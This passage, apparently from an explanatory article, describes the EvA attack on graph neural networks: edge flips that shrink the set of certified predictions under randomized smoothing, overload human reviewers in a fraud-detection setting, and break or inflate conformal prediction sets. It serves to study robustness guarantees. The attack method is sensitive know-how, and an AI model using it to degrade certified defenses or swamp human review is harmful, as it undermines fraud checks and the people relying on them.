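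EvA searched for edge flips that left as few nodes as possible above this threshold. Drawing new noisy copies for every candidate would have been slow, so it reused the copies of the clean graph and redrew the noise only for the flipped pairs. With a budget of 5% of the edges at the attacked nodes, certified accuracy fell below the accuracy of a model that doesn't use the graph. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so testing it on labelled nodes wouldn't reveal the attack.

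The proofs are still correct. A certificate for the clean graph holds for that graph and for any graph within its radius. EvA was allowed to add edges and make far more than three changes, so it could move the graph outside the region the original certificates covered. New certificates for the attacked graph are also valid, but fewer nodes qualify for one. If a bank sends every prediction without a certificate to a human reviewer, an attacker could overwhelm the reviewers by reducing the number of certified predictions.

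Akhondzadeh and colleagues also attacked conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of one. The set should contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method takes the model's scores for the correct labels of labeled nodes that were not used in training, and sets a threshold that about 90% of those scores reach. For a new node, it returns every label whose score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 0.3 and an account scores 0.6 for "fraudulent" and 0.4 for "honest", the set contains both.

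This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new nodes are statistically like the ones used to set the threshold. Edge flips chosen to harm the new nodes violate this assumption. As EvA's budget grew, the share of sets containing the correct label dropped quickly for an ordinary GCN and more slowly for an adversarially trained one.

In a separate attack, EvA made the sets larger, and both models were vulnerable. A set that contains both "fraudulent" and "honest" is always correct, but it doesn't help the bank decide whether to block the account.
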